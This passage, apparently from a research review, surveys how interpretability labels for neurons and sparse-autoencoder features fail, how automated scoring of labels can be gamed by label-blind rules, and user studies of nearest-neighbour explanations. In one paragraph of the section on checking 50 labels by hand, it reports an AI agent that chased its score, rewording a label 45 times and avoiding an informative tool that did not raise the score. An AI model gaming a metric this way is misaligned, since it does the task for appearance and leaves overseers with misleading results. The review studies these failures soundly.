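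Evidence is mixed on whether features keep their apparent meaning when the corpus changes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best features were about 80 percent accurate on the reading-comprehension dataset used for the search. Several also worked on equations with known or unknown variables, but they did badly on yes/no questions about a passage. The label "answerable question" would have been wrong for these features. In an earlier layer, the researchers found other features that did work on the yes/no questions and that the original search had missed. This case is only a parallel to the BERT case, because the researchers chose the features by accuracy rather than by reading exemplars.

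One feature did keep its meaning across datasets. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature of Llama 3.1 8B seemed to activate when the model was about to write a specific number or date that was probably made up. The researchers found the same pattern in the feature's top exemplars from 10,000 samples of a very different collection of chatbot conversations. This is the right kind of check, but it covers a single feature, and the people reading the exemplars already knew what pattern to expect.

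The choice of corpus may matter more as SAEs grow. Paulo and colleagues found that, on the same web text, about 10 percent of units in a 16,000-unit SAE activated fewer than 200 times, compared with about 30 percent in a 131,000-unit SAE. They suggest that the larger SAE learned more units specific to its training data.

### What lies below the top exemplars

Adding a second corpus does not help if the exemplars still come only from the top of a neuron's activation range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from that part of the range. They set neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, the number MILAN uses, together accounted for an average of only 0.258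 percent of its total effect, although each mattered about nine times as much as an average image. Even the top tenth of images accounted for only 31 percent.

The inputs that activate a neuron weakly can be quite different from those that activate it most strongly. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals, so its top exemplars would suggest a label such as "winter sports". Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so its top exemplars would suggest a label that concerns birds but is too narrow. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each neuron with a weighted list of concepts fitted to the whole range of activations. The list for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled".

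Top exemplars can also fail to reveal a spurious model feature, even in a unit whose correct label is known. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60 percent of the training images, position matched shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then examined the output unit for "square".

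The six top exemplars were all large squares and showed no preference for the left. The researchers also sampled six images at random from near the point where the unit's activation changes sign. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. These images suggest that a position on the left can partly make up for the wrong shape, and that a square elsewhere activates the unit less. A comparison of the network's internal representations confirmed that the network encoded position to some extent. Accuracy would not have revealed the bias, because at this level of bias the network did slightly better on unbiased test images than one trained without the bias.

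Six images are weak evidence, and the researchers knew which bias to look for. They therefore tried the idea on celebrity photographs, where only 1 percent of the training images showed blond men. They took images with moderate activations for each class, removed those with doubtful labels, and grouped the rest by similarity. One group contained only blond people with masculine features, which showed that the classifier associated blond hair with femininity.

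Retraining the classifier's last layer on a balanced selection of these images raised accuracy on the group it classified worst from 47.8 to 85.5 percent, but lowered average accuracy from 95.4 to 90.9 percent. An existing method that grouped all the images, not just those in the middle of the range, reached 53.7 percent on that group. This supports the claim that mid-range images contain information that is hard to find elsewhere. But O'Mahony and colleagues tested only output units and left hidden layers to future work.

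### Coffee and coffins

Some labels fail because they describe a word's meaning when the unit responds to its spelling. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 units for each of the model's 32 layers. The model o4-mini had written the labels from the units' activations on web text.

Some of the labels were good. One unit in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on coffee vocabulary in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. But a unit in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the word fragment "coff", and activated on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin".

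The researchers also *steered* the model, which means raising or lowering a unit's activation while the model writes. Given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they turned down the "coff" unit.

They found similar errors in other units:

- A unit labelled as concerning Morocco also activated on "morsel" and "morals".
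- A unit labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A unit labelled as concerning drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" alone. It mainly activated after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison".

Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the problem is poor labels or units that combine several concepts. For "coff", a poor label seems more likely, because one simple rule, the letters "coff", covers both coffee and coffins. Coffee is probably a much more common topic on the web, so the examples could easily have included no coffins, just as nine carton images could all show cats. A unit in layer 1 is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so the labelling method can produce a label that covers both when the examples include both.

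These cases show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to examine a representative sample, and they wrote the test passages themselves. Other researchers have found the same kind of error. *SAEExplainer* describes an SAE feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responds instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the wrong label failed to activate it. Tian and colleagues found eight features that scored above 0.9 for interpretability but did not activate on any of the ten new texts written to resemble their exemplars. Three of the eight may have failed only because the relevant words came at the very start of the new texts.

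### Matching the check to the error

Each case has a fairly cheap check that would probably have exposed the error:

| Case | Main source of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| BERT neuron 221 | Probing dataset | Compare top exemplars from several corpora without pooling them |
| BERT random directions | Reader, who takes coherence as proof of meaning | Mix in exemplars of random directions without identifying them |
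| ResNet-50 neuron 136 | Polysemantic unit, hidden by the activation range | Sample the whole range |
| "Square" output unit | Activation range | Look at images with middling activations |
| "References to coffee" | Reader (the labelling model), probably misled by the probing dataset | Try words with similar spelling and different meanings |
| "Drinks" unit | Reader, who chooses the wrong shared attribute | Keep "cup of" and replace the drink |

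A check that catches one kind of error can miss another. A second corpus would not show that the "coff" unit responds to more than coffee if that corpus were also mostly about coffee. Sampling the unit's whole range of responses would help only if the sample included the word "coffin". Replacing words is a more direct test, but the researcher must first decide what the label implies. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a unit for a grammatical property should keep responding when the particular words change, but a unit for a particular word need not.

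Steering can seem to confirm a wrong label. When Ronge and colleagues turned up the unit labeled "Morocco" and asked the model for a country in North Africa, its answer changed from Algeria to Morocco. The error became visible only when they turned up the unit on a prompt about the start of the day. The model then wrote "morning" repeatedly and never mentioned Morocco.

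## Measured accuracy of verbal labels and comparisons with examples

Ronge and colleagues found wrong labels by writing their own test passages for a few units. That takes too long for a directory with thousands of labels, so researchers usually have a language model do the testing. This *scorer* gets the label, but not the exemplars used to write it, and predicts how the unit will respond to other texts. The label's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

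### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons used *simulation*, in which the scorer predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations across all tokens in the test texts.

Paulo and colleagues argue that for an SAE feature it matters more to predict when the feature is active at all, since a typical one is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts. They treat a label as a yes/no classifier and test it in cheaper ways. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which of them activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, the researchers mark some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer decides whether the label describes the marked tokens. A common way to summarize the answers is balanced accuracy:

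$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{activating}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{non-activating})\big)$$

Random guessing gives 0.5.

A unit mentioned by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, can serve as an example. It activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" got a high simulation score. Suppose the test set consists of four invented texts, with one token per word:

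| Text | Activates the unit | Prediction from the label "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | yes | yes |
| We can't stop here | yes | yes |
| The bus stop closed | no | yes |
| The soup needs salt | no | no |

In simulation, the scorer predicts a high number for "stop" in three texts, but the unit responds to it in only two, equally strongly in both, so the correlation over the 16 tokens is 0.79. In detection, the scorer classifies both activating texts correctly but gets one of the other two wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. In fuzzing, the activating texts have "stop" marked and the others have one word marked at random. The wrong label causes an error only if the mark in the third text falls on "stop", so the expected balanced accuracy is about 0.94.

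If the text about the bus stop is replaced by another like the one about soup, the label gets a perfect score on all three tests. Most random texts are like the one about soup. Gao and colleagues say the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their units become more specific.

Paulo and colleagues note that a label which identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, as "stop" does here. Of the tests, fuzzing correlates best with simulation.

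Measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations was too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so they tried labels that a computer can check without a language model. Their method takes a text that activates the unit and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with padding to see whether it matters. The resulting label is a set of word patterns with gaps. For one unit, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, but for another they were 0.06 and 0.05. Such patterns could distinguish "don't stop" from "bus stop", but they can't express a topic or a tone.

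None of these tests suits a unit that is best described by its effect on the model's output. The "reputation" unit that Paulo and colleagues found scored only 0.6 on detection. For such units they propose *intervention scoring*. The researchers change the unit's activation while the model writes, and a scorer judges how much more probable the label $z$ becomes after reading the result:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\text{text with the change}) - \log p(z\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

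A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

### High scores without reading the label

A score is evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to achieve it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some public test sets fail this requirement. Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small typically have twenty activating excerpts and five non-activating ones. The activating excerpts are 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91.3 percent of the time. Marks on the non-activating excerpts almost never fall there, so a scorer can use the position of the marks to tell the two kinds apart without the label.

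Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, regardless of the label and the text. Its balanced accuracy over 1,001 stored tests of 500 units was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' scores. The counting rule doesn't depend on which version Neuronpedia used.

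OpenAI's test sets for simulation have a different flaw, because they list the top exemplars first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and nowhere else scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Chen's algebra shows why such a rule can succeed. The correlation splits into a part from within texts and a part from between them:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)} + r_b\sqrt{s\,\hat s}$$

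$r_w$ measures how well the predictions identify the right tokens within each text, and $r_b$ how well they identify the right texts. The share of variation that lies between texts is $s$ for the real activations and $\hat s$ for the predicted ones. When half the texts are top exemplars, a scorer can do fairly well by identifying those texts, even without identifying which tokens matter.

The language models did not necessarily use this clue. They rarely followed the ninth-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, although each scorer had only 16 such items. Labels also helped when Chen removed the clue by cutting ordinary text at random places. On these excerpts, a commercial model called Jev achieved an average correlation of 0.331 over 49 units, compared with 0.013 when Chen swapped the labels between units. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the original labels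 and 0.019 with the swapped ones. The labels therefore contain information, but the stored scores are a poor measure of how much. Chen recommends publishing each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

### Good scores for an untrained model

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with weights replaced by random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 units from each SAE and then scored the labels by fuzzing.

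The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the gap was wider for small models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input every time. Scores fell almost to chance, so the test can at least detect a complete lack of structure.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs normally on a random language model, whereas Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the SAE. A random network still treats each word consistently, so an SAE can find units that respond to a single word, and the labels for those units may be correct. Heap and colleagues found that units from random models tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, while units from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The average label score did not reflect this difference. It measures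 whether labels match units, so testing whether a unit reflects learning requires a comparison with a random model.

### Second meanings and strength of activation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that yes/no tests can fail to detect polysemantic units. They imagine a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both of which are rare. A random sample of test texts may include neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the scorer correctly predicts that none of the texts will activate the unit.

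This objection applies less to Paulo and colleagues' version of detection, which includes activating excerpts from across the range of activation strengths. If half of those excerpts mentioned Los Angeles, the label's score would drop. The second meaning could still go undetected if it activated the unit only weakly and the test used top exemplars.

Zhang and Wang's alternative is to show the scorer three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the unit's range, and have it rank them using the label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. They applied this test to more than 28,000 units from over 600 SAEs, grouping the units by *dominance*, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a unit supplies:

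$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

The scorer ranked the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of units, those that contribute most to an SAE's account of the model, and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest. The dominant units were therefore slightly harder to label, though 35 percent of SAEs did not show this difference. A low ranking score does not necessarily mean that a unit has two meanings, because it may have one meaning that varies in degree in ways a short label fails to capture. But the researchers found a similar pattern in 210 artificial SAEs whose true concepts they knew, using a test that required no language model.

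### Checking 50 labels by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels themselves instead of relying on a score. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label them with Delphi, the software that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues. They judged 19 of the 50 labels (38 percent) to be faulty:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input to a unit that seemed to be mainly about the model's next word.
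- Two were factually wrong. One said "short substrings" for a unit that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers described in 14.

With only 50 labels, the true rate for this SAE could plausibly be between about 26 and 52 percent. The figure also depends on what counts as a fault, since a reader could still learn something from a rambling label.

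The researchers then had specialists in interpretability write labels for 27 of the units. The specialists could try their own prompts and steer the model. An AI agent with similar tools labelled the same units. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the labels, including by how closely a separate embedding model matched each label to activating texts:

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
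|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The specialists' labels scored much lower than the software's on detection and fuzzing. For one unit, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent on detection. A specialist's label, which added "thus far" and "to date" and specified the active word in each phrase, scored 59 percent.

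Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the specialists' labels were better and that the scorer could not handle the detail. More than 98 percent of a unit's activations lie below the top of its range. The texts there are more varied, so a label that covers them needs qualifications. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers judged the labels better by the same criteria the specialists wrote them to meet. Some of the specialists' labels may have been wrong. In either case, the score depends on the model that reads the label as well as on the label, so a stronger model or a person might rank the labels differently.

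The agent treated its score as the goal. In one run, it tested four theories about a unit, then reworded the unit's label 45 times to try to raise the score by two points. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have revealed the units concerned with output, because steering did not raise its score.

### People judging labels across all images

Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers apply the labels, which avoids the weaknesses of using a language model as scorer. Workers saw a label with 15 photographs and selected those it fitted, without seeing the unit's activations. The researchers then correlated the workers' judgements with the activations across all images, because ratings of top exemplars alone measure only recall, not how well a label fits images that activate the unit less strongly.

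The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers and compared five methods, for a total cost of 720 dollars:

| Method | Source of the label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | The listed concept that best fits the whole activation range | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | A model of images and text matches activations to a list of concepts | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language model agent runs experiments | 0.125 |
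| INVERT | The class name that best separates high from low activations | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe top exemplars | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations can also produce the weighted lists described earlier, but here it had to choose a single concept.

Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the table suggests. Oikarinen and Weng invented the top two methods, though Oikarinen also helped develop the one that came last. Linear Explanations uses an image-text model, SigLIP, to decide which concepts appear in a picture, and the study also used SigLIP to help combine the workers' answers. When the answers were combined without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first for both classifiers, but its lead over the runner-up shrank to about 0.02 or 0.03, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02. There is stronger evidence that the more elaborate language-model methods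 brought no improvement.

All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Some of the shortfall comes from workers' mistakes and some from polysemantic neurons that no single concept can describe. In a separate automated test on one of the classifiers, weighted lists averaging about two concepts scored 0.35, compared with 0.30 for single concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language models to do better on SAE features because top exemplars represent those features more fully.

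### People explaining a unit and then predicting it

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, combined examples and words in one experiment. They chose two SAE features from a model applied to bird photographs, one that responds to bare branches and one that responds to water. For each feature, participants saw five top-activating photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 squares, with a number on every square showing whether the activation there was low (0), medium (1) or high (2). Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted the number for each square in ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random.

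Of the 21 people who started, the researchers kept 16 and excluded the rest for explanations that were missing or very vague. They gave the same task to Google's Gemma model, which read captions of the squares instead of seeing the pictures. The scores are correlations between predicted and real numbers:

| Unit | Participants' average | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

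Most participants gave the correct labels, branches and water, but their predictions of unit activations were only moderately good and varied widely. One participant could see what separated squares marked 0 from those marked 1, but not what separated 1 from 2.

Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of the photographs in which the unit was not active anywhere, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This suggests precise wording is associated with better predictions, although more careful participants may simply have done both tasks better.

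The experiment does not show how much the words themselves contributed, because everyone had seen the exemplars and no group received only a label. Excluding people with vague explanations probably also raised the average. The experiment tested only two units, both easy to name, so the results are weak evidence about units in general.

### Images generated from descriptions of monkey neurons

The best evidence that words can accurately describe what a unit responds to comes from neuroscience. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of a macaque monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They used *digital twins*, neural networks trained to predict the recorded neurons' responses to pictures.

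For each neuron, the procedure went as follows:

1. The twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers took the top 15.
2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Gemini summarized the 15 captions in a short description of what the neuron prefers.
4. It turned the description into prompts, from which an image generator made new pictures.
5. The researchers shifted, rotated and resized each picture to maximise the twin's predicted response.

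They then checked whether the best resulting picture would activate the neuron more strongly than 95 percent of natural photographs do. It did for 96.1 percent of the neurons in each area. When they applied step 5 to randomly chosen photographs, only 8.8 percent of V4 neurons and 8.1 percent of V1 neurons passed. When they raised the threshold to 99 percent of natural photographs, 84.4 percent of V4 neurons passed, compared with none when they used random photographs.

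The image generator received only the written description of each neuron, not the exemplars, so the description must have contained much of what matters. For V4, these descriptions include combinations such as a round, glossy, eye-like shape surrounded by skin texture.

The test is lenient in some ways. A description needs only one successful picture to pass, so passing shows that it can lead to a strong response, not that every matching image would produce one. Like other tests that generate images from labels, this one also favours narrow descriptions, so "eyes" could pass for a neuron that prefers both eyes and buttons. The search in step 5 supplies the position, size and rotation, which matter a great deal for V1 neurons because many respond to edges at a particular angle. A description that mentions stripes but gets the angle wrong could therefore still pass. The responses are also predictions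 by the twins, not new recordings from monkeys.

Lad and colleagues also described what suppresses each neuron that is normally active enough for suppression to be visible. These descriptions worked for 97.6 percent of these neurons in V4 but only 56.6 percent in V1, where random photographs worked for 23.5 percent. They suggest that language may be poorly suited to some simple visual properties. That would support the view that some units respond to patterns people can recognise but not name, and that pictures explain such units better.

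### Labels made without exemplars

Lad and colleagues' descriptions, like most labels, depend on the top exemplars. Some methods avoid this by having a model describe its own internal state. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, researchers gave the language model Gemma 2B a prompt asking for the meaning of the word "X". As the model processed the prompt, they replaced its internal state at "X" with the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of an SAE feature, multiplied by a constant. The model then defined the direction as though it were a word.

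The constant matters a great deal. When it is too small, the model produces contradictory definitions, and when it is too large, the definitions could fit almost anything. The researchers generated 32 explanations per unit with different constants and had Llama 70B compare them with the labels on Neuronpedia, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few top exemplars. Llama found agreement for about half the units. The researchers took 100 of the others and judged both explanations themselves:

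| Judgement | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation was right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the exemplar-based label was right | 9 | 21 |
| Both were right | 30 | 29 |
| Both were wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 13 | 15 |

Under the lenient standard, a definition of "compile" counts as a correct label for a unit that responds specifically to that word. Under the strict standard, neither method is more accurate. The comparison favours self-explanation, because a stronger model with more exemplars would probably have written better labels than GPT-3.5 did. The methods often failed on different units, so it is worth reading both kinds of label.

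Self-explanation has trouble with units that respond to spelling. For a unit that activates on words starting with "Char", the model wrote definitions that seemed to refer to "charity" or "charming", and a reader could not have guessed the real pattern from them. The exemplar-based label for the "coff" unit failed in a similar way, so leaving out exemplars does not prevent labels that describe meaning when the unit responds to letters.

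Natural language autoencoders test a text description of a model's whole internal state by trying to rebuild that state from the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together, a *verbalizer* that describes the activations and a *reconstructor* that rebuilds them. They use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the reconstructor is needed because nobody can grade the text directly without knowing what an activation really encodes, and nobody knows that. According to the paper's abstract, the explanations become more informative as training continues, although the training rewards only reconstruction.

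This check has no equivalent for example inputs. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less information. But a false statement can persist if it helps the reconstructor, which fits the finding in *From Correlation to Cause* that false claims persist through training. The verbalizer also learns from complete internal states, so a good result on this check does not show that it can label a single unit.

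### Why the scores cannot settle the comparison

In the experiments with people, some participants saw exemplars and others saw labels, but for different units and different tasks.

| Study | What people received | What they judged | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Exemplars | Which of two photographs activates the unit | About 80% correct | 50% |
| *SAEExplainer* | A label | Which of two similar texts activates the unit | 87% correct | 50% |
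| Oikarinen and colleagues | A label | Which photographs fit the label | Correlation of 0.12 to 0.19 | 0 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Exemplars, then their own description | How strongly each square activates the unit | Correlation of 0.51 and 0.63 | 0 |

The studies differ in too many ways for the first two rows to show that labels are better, or for the last two to show that exemplars are. In the first pair, *SAEExplainer* tested SAE features of a language model with three annotators and the best available labels, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested ordinary units of image classifiers with online workers. In the second pair, Chiaburu and colleagues tested two easily named units, half of their photographs were top exemplars, and their participants predicted activation strength directly.

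The invented carton unit shows how much the task alone can change the result. Someone might conclude, from nine pictures or from the label "cat", that the unit responds to cats. That person gets 90 or 45 percent right on the two-photograph task, depending on which wrong photograph is shown, and their predictions have a correlation of 0.27 over the whole dataset. Two studies could therefore get different results only because they used different test images.

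Two results described earlier concern both forms of explanation for the same units, but neither shows which form explains them better. Paulo and Belrose found a link between people's accuracy and label scores, which shows that some units are easier to explain in either form. Tian and colleagues added labels to exemplars in a preliminary test, but the test involved no people.

A direct comparison would randomly sample units and give each participant example inputs, a label written from those same examples, both, or neither. All participants would then predict activations for the same new inputs, including near misses and inputs from the middle of the activation range. With accuracy near 80 percent, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would require roughly 1,100 independent judgements per group. The actual number would be larger because answers from the same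 person or about the same unit are not independent, but probably still well below the 76,000 that Zimmermann and colleagues analysed.

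## User studies of nearest-neighbour explanations

A nearest neighbour explains one decision, whereas exemplars explain one unit, so studies of neighbours are only indirect evidence about units. If $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the list of activations that one layer of a classifier produces for an input $x$, a common measure of the distance between two inputs is

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}(x)-\mathbf{h}(x')\rVert^2=\sum_i\big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big)^2$$

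The distance between two photographs sums the differences across every unit in the layer. Two photographs can therefore be close because they share fur, pose and background, and a viewer cannot tell which unit responds to which. Participants in these studies also usually judge whether the classifier's answer is right, which depends partly on what they already know about dogs or birds. Participants in the two-photograph experiments on units predicted an activation instead.

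The studies can still show how people use retrieved photographs as evidence. They measure whether resemblance persuades people too easily, whether marking regions or adding contrasting images helps, and what people do when the model is wrong.

### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs with the answer and confidence of an image classifier, ResNet-34. Participants decided whether each answer was right. Some saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the photograph's three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class. About half the participants judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds.

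The test set contained equal numbers of photographs the classifier got right, photographs it got wrong, and *adversarial* images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make it fail. The classifier was therefore wrong on about two thirds of the images.

| Shown besides the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
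| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neighbours worked best on ImageNet, where an misclassified image often looks visibly different from real examples of the predicted class. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, for example, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Eleven machine learning researchers did the same ImageNet task, and the six with neighbours averaged 76.7 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the five with GradCAM.

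On dogs, people were less accurate with neighbours than with no explanation. But when the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, neighbours gave the best result for dogs too, at 82.9 percent. A tendency to accept the classifier's answers could explain both results. Participants with explanations did accept more answers, except those with the main-object heatmap. Accepting more answers improves accuracy when most are right, but reduces it in the mixed set, where two thirds were wrong. Someone who rejected every answer in that set would have scored about 67 percent, better than any of the dog groups.

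Before each question, all participants, including the "nothing" group, saw a definition of the predicted class and three of its training images, chosen at random from those the classifier had recognised confidently. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding the nearest images to these examples. The benefit of having any examples at all could be larger.

### Marking the parts that match

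People shown whole photographs have to guess which details the classifier compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that compare parts of images. Each finds the 50 training images most similar to the new one, reorders them by the similarity of five pairs of small patches, and chooses the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five images from that class with the matching patches marked.

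The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each kind of explanation on each of two datasets. Half of the answers they judged were wrong. The results for bird species include:

| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 64.8% | about 96% | 33.2% |
| Neighbours with matching parts marked | 69.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% |

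(The 96 percent follows from the overall rejection rate of 18.5 percent.)

These groups judged answers from different classifiers, so some of the differences between the groups may come from the classifiers' mistakes. In a cleaner test, people saw the same images with the marks hidden. For the classifier in the table, accuracy was 69.7 percent with the marks and 65.7 percent without them. For the other classifier, it was 67.6 percent with the marks and 64.1 percent without them. Marking the matching parts therefore helped people judge the classifiers' answers about birds.

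On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference, and the group without explanations did best, at 81.6 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the group shown plain neighbours. The 2021 result may differ because everyone in that study judged the same classifier. Most people also know what a toaster looks like, but they may need help noticing which part of a bird distinguishes it from a similar species.

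Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, found much weaker evidence for highlighting. They showed 163 people 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs, each with one neighbour. In half of the pairs, boxes marked the most important region of the photograph and the corresponding region of the neighbour. Participants rated how far they agreed with the classifier, from 1 to 5. One group saw boxes on one half of the pairs and a second group saw them on the other half, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same photographs with and without boxes.

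The only reliable effect of the boxes came from an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the data. They looked at four ambiguous photographs in one of the two halves, such as a pie decorated with lemon that the classifier called "lemon". Participants rated the classifier's answers for these photographs 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. A one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, gave p = 0.036. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

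Unlike the marks on the birds, the boxes made people slightly more willing to agree with answers that were officially wrong. Those people weren't necessarily mistaken, since the pie photograph did contain lemon and the box showed that the classifier had responded to it. Highlighting can correctly explain why a classifier gave a wrong answer and still make that answer more convincing.

### Why neighbours from one class persuade

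When a classifier gives a wrong answer, a search restricted to the predicted class still returns the images in that class that look most like the new one. The strength of such a match as evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{close match}\mid\text{answer right})}{P(\text{close match}\mid\text{answer wrong})}$$

The ratio is high for lorikeets and bee-eaters, because few lorikeets look like a bee-eater. For two species of tern it may be close to 1, because a good match exists in either case. Images from the predicted class also don't show whether another species would match even better. Top exemplars have a similar weakness, because they leave out inputs that fit a wrong label but don't activate the unit.

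In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy with 60 lay people. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted bird species, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. The researchers drew the questions from a set in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong.

| Neighbours shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
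|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five likely species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw only one species accepted 78 percent of the wrong answers. Seeing other species for contrast made people more suspicious of all answers, but also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw one species, and 29 points more often when they saw five. If right and wrong answers are weighted equally, accuracy was 56.6 percent with one species and 64.5 percent with five, so the improvement is closer to eight points than ten.

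(The paper also says that people in the 2022 study accepted wrong bird answers 81.5 percent of the time. That figure is their acceptance rate for all answers. For wrong ones it was about 67 percent.)

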